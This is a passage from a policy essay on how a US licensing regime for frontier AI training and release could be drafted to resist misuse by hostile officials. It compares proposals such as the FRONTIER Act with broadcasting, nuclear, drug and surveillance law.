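Much of the pressure on licence holders never becomes a formal decision. Carr's podcast remark changed what viewers saw that night without an FCC order that ABC could challenge. Counting refused and revoked licences would therefore miss most of the problem. NPR notes that the FCC rarely takes a licence away, and this was still the case while ABC was keeping candidates off its programmes.

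These cases show how licences can be misused, but they can't be used to calculate how often it happens, because they are famous only because something went wrong and somebody could prove it. The FCC licenses more than 15,000 radio and television stations, and most renewals are routine. However, the known cases could also understate how common misuse is. If Nixon had not recorded himself, the challenges in Florida might look like ordinary business rivalry, and there may be similar episodes that nobody recorded.

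### Where the comparison with AI training fails

A broadcasting regulator has to choose between qualified applicants because two radio stations cannot use the same frequency in the same city. Developers can train models at the same time, so an AI authority never has to refuse one in order to license another. It therefore does not need broadcasting law's broad test of which applicant would serve the public better, and copying that test would give it unnecessary discretion.

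The possible harm from AI is also different. A book or a radio programme can do damage, but it cannot give an amateur a working plan for a biological weapon. The failures of press licensing are a warning about how officials behave, but they do not prove that checking a dangerous model in advance is wrong. Nuclear power is a better comparison for this kind of harm, since one serious mistake can hurt thousands of people who never agreed to the risk.

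But the nuclear comparison is also imperfect, because engineers can calculate roughly what a reactor will do if its cooling fails and check the calculation against decades of experiments, while nobody can yet do this for an AI model that has not been trained. An AI authority would have the NRC's power to stop a project, but not the science that limits how the NRC can use that power. A reactor also has to be near its customers, while an AI developer might rent chips in another country, so refusing a licence could drive a company abroad without removing the danger.

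Broadcasters apply to renew their licences every eight years. A developer that released a new model every three months and needed a licence for each would apply 32 times in the same period. Each application would give the government another chance to ask for something. Even a developer that expected to win a lawsuit over one application would have a strong reason not to sue, because it could lose the agency's goodwill for the next 31.

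ABC also had advantages in court that an AI developer might lack. Its programmes are plainly speech, and the president had repeatedly stated his motives on social media.

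## Writing and checking a licence that is hard to misuse

A developer without ABC's advantages in court would depend mainly on the wording of the licensing law. Drafters can make a licence much harder to misuse, but almost every safeguard also makes it harder to stop a model that really is dangerous.

### Criteria and a duty to grant

When Congress lists measurable criteria for a licence, it also has to decide whether the agency "may" or "shall" grant the licence to an applicant who meets them. If the law says "may", an official can accept every test result and still refuse, whereas under "shall" the official has to point to a failed test to refuse.

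American handgun-carry permits show how much this wording matters. By 2022, 43 states gave a permit to anyone who met set conditions, while California, New York and a few others let officials judge who deserved one. Sheriff Laurie Smith of Santa Clara County, California, gave few permits to ordinary residents but favoured campaign donors and other well-connected people. She resigned in 2022, days before a jury in a civil trial found her guilty of corruption.

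A duty to license every model that passes the listed tests would also stop an honest official from refusing a dangerous one. The earlier example of three identical applications included tests of theft, biology and emergency shutdown, but no test of hacking. An agency limited to those tests in April 2026 would have had to license a successor to Mythos that passed them, even though Anthropic had just withheld Mythos from the public because of its skill at breaking into software.

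The central conflict in drafting a licence is that a rule stopping a hostile official from inventing a danger also stops a careful one from acting on a real danger that Congress did not foresee. Adding "any other serious risk" to the criteria would let the careful official act, but it would also let the hostile one invent dangers.

Congress could instead let the agency add a test by public rule, as long as the test applied to every applicant. An agency with good cause can skip the usual public comment period, so a hacking test might take effect within weeks. A hostile official could still design a test that only one developer would fail, but would have to do so openly and defend the test in court. The agency would need a separate emergency power for a danger that could not wait weeks.

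The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. Congress, is stricter about changes to its thresholds. The under secretary of commerce for AI security could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but never lower them, and a change would take effect only after 180 days. An official therefore couldn't lower a threshold to catch one critic. But if dangerous models fall below the thresholds as algorithms improve, only Congress could bring them back under the Act.

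### Automatic approval

A deadline does little for an applicant if nothing happens when the agency misses it. Congress can have the licence take effect on a fixed day unless the agency has refused it in writing.

The United States already lets some dangerous work begin if the regulator does not object in time. A company that wants to test a new drug on people may start 30 days after sending its plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), unless the agency tells it to wait. Large mergers follow a similar rule, but officials can extend the waiting period by demanding more documents, and the clock does not run again until the companies supply them. An AI law should therefore let the licensing agency stop the clock only once, for a named item and for a fixed number of days.

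Deadlines can make reviewers careless. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn examined drugs that the FDA had approved in the two months before a deadline. Companies were more likely to withdraw these drugs later for safety reasons, and the drugs were more likely to need a serious new warning. FDA officials disputed the data, and the researchers corrected some of it but stood by their main finding. The FDA could miss a deadline without the drug being approved automatically, so an AI agency might be under even more pressure if a missed deadline meant automatic approval.

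A government that disliked safety rules could also get every application approved by leaving the agency short of staff. Sending undecided applications to a judge would make this harder, as it would when a commission lacks a quorum.

In the earlier example the tests took 30 days, so a 45-day limit would leave 15 days for the decision. A 45-day wait would be nearly as long as a typical lead at the frontier. But a developer can apply for a training licence while it is still preparing its data and chips, so the wait would set it back less than a 45-day delay to a finished model would.

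### Written reasons and court review

If an agency must publish its reasons on the day it refuses a licence, it cannot easily replace them later with better ones. But a full explanation may help criminals. If the agency refused a licence because a model had explained how to make a toxin more stable, the public reasons should not repeat the method. Congress could allow a secret annex, but a judge would have to check that the public version left out no more than necessary. Otherwise, an official could hide all the important reasons in the annex.

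Federal judges may see secret evidence without a security clearance, but the lawyers who argue before them need one, and the executive branch grants it. In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of lawyers at several firms he opposed. Judges blocked the orders, but a developer with an urgent case could not have waited for those rulings. A licensing law could have the court keep a panel of lawyers who already hold clearances, so that the government could not choose its opponent's lawyer after a dispute began.

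The court that approves surveillance of suspected spies shows why such lawyers are needed. From 1979 to 2012 it rejected 11 of nearly 34,000 government applications. Officials often revised weak requests before a ruling, so the judges were less lenient than that figure suggests, but they normally heard only the government's side. In 2015 Congress provided for outside lawyers in important cases.

In Britain, security-cleared lawyers called special advocates can see secret evidence against a person, but they usually cannot discuss it with that person once they have seen it. A special advocate would not have helped the applicant in the earlier example, whose engineer had only been visiting his mother, because the advocate could not have asked the engineer about the visit. A judge should therefore be able to order the government to disclose the substance of an allegation, even though this may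 sometimes reveal an informant. If the government thinks that risk is too great, it should have to drop the allegation.

The law should also set the judge a deadline, perhaps 21 days, and keep the training run on hold until then. Rushing may lead the judge to make mistakes in favour of either side, but a long delay would in effect be a ruling for the agency.

### A ban on content conditions

The Center for American Progress finds it easy to imagine officials secretly refusing to allow a model's release unless it gives certain answers. It has no evidence that this has happened, but notes that the Trump administration has already issued an order against "woke AI", which covers models that federal agencies buy. A government can set terms more easily for the models it buys than for those others buy, and a licence could give it control over both.

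The law could forbid the agency from considering, or setting conditions on, what a model says about politics, history, religion or public officials. The agency could still set conditions on help with listed weapons and crimes. The law should also make any side agreement about a model's answers unenforceable, because an official who cannot write a demand into the licence may make it privately.

The FRONTIER Act contains no such ban. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the earlier draft of the Great American AI Act would only have told the commerce secretary to study how officials pressure AI companies over their models' output and to recommend ways for people to seek redress. The secretary would have been in charge of that study even if they had applied such pressure themselves.

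The ban would stop the agency from refusing a licence because a model might manipulate millions of voters, perhaps for a foreign government, without helping anyone build a weapon. Fraud and election laws cover some of this harm, usually after it has happened. Losing this power has a real downside, but a government that could license models by how they persuade voters would have a strong interest in which ones were approved.

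### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed emergency power of any proposal so far. The commerce secretary could begin with a provisional order, based only on a preliminary view that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would normally have to warn the developer and allow it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip both steps if the danger was too close.

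| Day | What happens at the latest |
|---|---|
| 0 | The secretary serves a provisional order |
| 10 | The developer asks for a hearing |
| 40 | The secretary decides the hearing |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | The final order lapses, unless the secretary renews it for up to 90 more days |

Several of these rules would restrain a hostile secretary. At the hearing, the secretary would have to show the developer the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supported it. The order would have to state what would end it, and the secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts. Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days.

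The weakness is that courts ordinarily could not review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one. A secretary could therefore suspend a model for 45 days, nearly as long as a typical lead over rivals, then let the order lapse and never have to defend it before a judge. The bill still allows claims that the emergency power itself, or the secretary's authority, is unconstitutional, but it is less clear that a developer could use that exception to argue that the secretary was punishing it for criticism.

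Final orders have a different problem, because the secretary would have to consult the under secretary but could renew them every 90 days without anyone's consent. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security would also consult other officials, the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, before ordering a shutdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. The same president can dismiss all of these officials.

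The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress might be able to override a restriction on a model, but experience with national emergencies suggests this would seldom work. In 1976 Congress gave itself the power to end a president's emergency by a vote of both houses. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that such votes have no legal force unless they go to the president for signature. Congress therefore usually needs two-thirds of each house to end an emergency that a president wants to keep. In 2025 the government was still renewing the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979.

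An order should therefore end unless somebody outside the executive branch agrees to continue it. The law might let the agency stop a model at once for any serious danger, including one that no test covers, but require it to persuade a judge within 14 days to continue the order. Federal judges' own emergency orders usually last that long when the other side has had no chance to reply. After 90 days, the order would lapse unless Congress passed a law to extend it.

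This is the best available way to restrain a hostile official while leaving a careful one free to act. The careful official could respond immediately to an unforeseen danger, while the hostile one could halt a developer's work for only two weeks before facing a judge. There is still a safety risk, because the developer could resume work on a dangerous model if the judge did not understand the evidence or Congress failed to vote while the danger remained.

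### A public register and an expiry date

A public register would list every application with its date, the decision, any conditions or waivers, and each time the agency paused the deadline for deciding. The university consortium in the earlier example, which received questions instead of a decision, could then show that the agency had treated it differently from the government's friends.

Chip exports show what happens when licensing records are not public. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 a House committee chairman released records that showed the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May. The buyers included Tencent and Alibaba, both now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The department may have had good reasons, and no approved chips had shipped by then. But outsiders could not question the approvals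 until a member of Congress published the records.

A register for AI would also let rivals and foreign spies see who was about to train a large model. The agency could withhold the technical details for a year, but it should publish dates and outcomes immediately, because those would reveal any unequal treatment.

An expiry date forces Congress to look at this record before renewing the power, but it can also end a useful law. From 2007, the Department of Homeland Security checked whether chemical plants were protecting dangerous materials from terrorists. Its authority lapsed in July 2023 because the Senate did not renew it in time, and inspections stopped. Two years later, Congress had still not restored the authority.

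To reduce that risk, Congress could let the power to refuse a licence expire, perhaps after five years, but keep the duties to test models and report incidents. Officials would still learn of a serious danger, even if they had to ask a court to stop it.

### Rules without a power to refuse

Several existing laws try to make AI safer without letting anyone refuse permission in advance. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. By then, frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must register through a state website, according to The Paypers. They must also publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California's SB 53 has required published frameworks since January 2026 but allows 15 days to report an incident.

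Registration can turn into permission if an official is allowed to reject the form. A state office could keep finding a filing incomplete and then fine the developer for not registering. New York has not explained how it will act against companies that fail to register. The FRONTIER Act similarly bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current statement about its ownership, and the under secretary would decide what form the statement takes. A drafter can keep registration from becoming permission by making it valid on the day the developer sends it and letting officials correct errors afterwards.

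California's law leaves even less room for refusal, because a developer's framework doesn't need anyone's approval. A hostile attorney general could still pursue one company for small departures from its framework and ignore the same faults in another. The larger problem for safety is that a developer can publish a weak framework and follow it perfectly. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups argued that companies could not be trusted to write their own safety rules. They asked for binding government standards with compulsory independent audits, but not for a licence to train.

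Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits but does not license the auditors, so a developer may be able to shop for a lenient one. Licensing the auditors would help prevent that, but it would give officials the power to refuse auditors, which is less visible than refusing developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary would have to find every element of an assessor's plan adequate before licensing the assessor, and the bill sets no deadline for that decision.

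Suppose the under secretary licensed only one assessor with room for new clients, and it declined to work for a developer that the president disliked. The developer would have no way to obey the law and could be penalised up to $1 million a day. An under secretary who opposed the scheme could block it by licensing nobody, because the duty to hire an assessor begins only a year after the first suitable one gets a licence. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on the number of assessors and how much work they could take. Congress should also excuse a developer that could not find one.

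The European Union requires notice instead of permission. Under its AI Act, a developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed, or will cross, 10^25 operations. The Commission may later require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can therefore still refuse a model after release, when the developer has customers to lose. The Commission may restrict a model where it finds this "necessary and appropriate", which is a broad test. But it has to examine an existing model, which gives a court more to review than a prediction about a future one.

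Under liability rules, the developer decides whether to train a model. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed making developers liable if they fail to take reasonable precautions against hacking by AI agents that they had reason to know could hack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to block a developer that had committed or attempted a hacking offence, but a judge would decide whether to block it. Insurers could also prevent training by refusing cover, if developers could not risk training a model without it. A large company could pay its own claims, but a university probably could not.

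For most models, registration, incident reports and audits would give officials much of the information that a licence would, while giving them far less control over who may compete. A licence has a real advantage only where a single training run could cause a disaster before anyone had time to report a problem or obtain an order. Drafters who think that is likely should require a licence for those runs and apply the lighter rules to the rest.

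### Whether a statute would restrain the government

The administration's conduct in 2026 gives supporters of a statute a strong argument. Officials held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI without a published standard, so the absence of a licensing law did not protect either company. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions but require disclosure and access to the courts, whatever legal authority a government uses. However, Trump said in September that existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

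The argument against a statute is that a power is easier to resist when its legal basis is in doubt. The June order against Anthropic rested on a disputed reading of export law, and a clear statute would have removed the dispute. When the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills in 1952, Justice Robert Jackson explained that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action. A later president would also inherit the statutory power, along with an agency, a budget and staff, and Congress would find it hard to take that power back.

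Congress faced a similar choice over surveillance. For decades, presidents had wiretapped people without warrants for national security reasons. In 1978 Congress required them to get a warrant from a special court, and it made that law and the ordinary criminal wiretap laws the "exclusive means" for such surveillance inside the country. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to collect some international communications without the court's warrants. Newspapers revealed the programme in 2005, and in 2008 Congress expanded the government's surveillance power by legalising a broad version of it. The 1978 law had probably restrained presidents for more than 20 years, but it did not stop one who was determined to evade it.

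The FRONTIER Act uses the same phrase. It would make its emergency orders the exclusive means for any official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction imposed on that ground. The clause might even cover an informal request like the one to OpenAI, because it applies to any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model.

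But whether the clause applies depends on the reason the government gives. If a future commerce secretary cited foreign military intelligence, as Lutnick did in June, rather than an imminent catastrophe, the clause might not apply. The government would then have both the new emergency power and the old export power.

The case for a statute is therefore good only if the statute replaces the informal power, and it is much stronger for release than for training. Officials have already restricted releases, so a law with deadlines and court review could leave developers freer than they are now. Nobody in government has yet claimed a general power to forbid training runs, so a training licence would create that power without ending any existing abuse.

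### Checking four proposals

A drafter can test any proposal by asking how a hostile official would use each part of it. In this table, a part passes if the official could not use it to keep out a qualified developer without plainly breaking the law.

| Question | S. 5493 (Sanders) | FRONTIER Act | S. 2938 (Hawley–Blumenthal) | 2026 executive framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rule? | Fail: 10^25 operations is clear, but the definition of superintelligence is not | Pass: 10^26 operations, with revenue and spending tests for heavier duties | Partly: 10^26 is clear, but the bill also covers anyone who "owns" or "substantially modifies" a system | Fail: the NSA director decides, using a secret test |
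| Who decides? | Fail: the president can dismiss the head of the new department | Fail: the president can dismiss the commerce secretary | Fail: the president can dismiss the energy secretary | Fail: the president controls every official involved |
| By what standard? | Fail: the department has yet to write the rules | Partly: the harms are narrow, but "imminent" is loose | Partly: a bad result cannot block release, but a demand for more material can | Fail: no published standard |
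| By what deadline? | Fail: no fixed end to the pause | Partly: orders lapse, but the secretary can keep renewing final ones | Fail: none for the secretary's demands | Partly: 30 days for early access, but no limit on the wait for public release |
| With what appeal? | Unclear: probably only ordinary court review | Partly: a court can act, but usually only after a final order | Partly: only ordinary court review, which is slow | Fail: a request leaves nothing to appeal, and most export orders escape the usual review |
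| Who can change the rules? | Fail: the secretary adjusts the threshold every year | Pass: officials can only raise the thresholds, with 180 days' notice | Pass: a new definition needs a joint resolution of Congress | Fail: officials can change them in secret |

All four fail the question of who decides, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* a drafter can do little about that except give a court the final decision. The Sanders bill also fails most of the other questions because it leaves so much to a department that does not exist yet. Its sponsors could fix some of these failures by writing the grounds for refusal and a deadline into the bill.

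The FRONTIER Act does best, partly because it does not require developers to get permission. To remove its worst weaknesses, the Act should let a court review a provisional order from the first day and extend the exclusive-means clause to every safety or security reason for restricting a model.

The six questions test only how well a law resists misuse. A law that stopped no dangerous models could still pass all six, so a drafter also has to ask whether officials could act in time against a danger like Mythos. The FRONTIER Act probably gives them enough power to do so, as long as the model is above the compute threshold and the secretary is willing to use that power.

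There may soon be a chance to make these changes. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her reported revisions concern state laws, incident reports, and AI systems that help to build new models.
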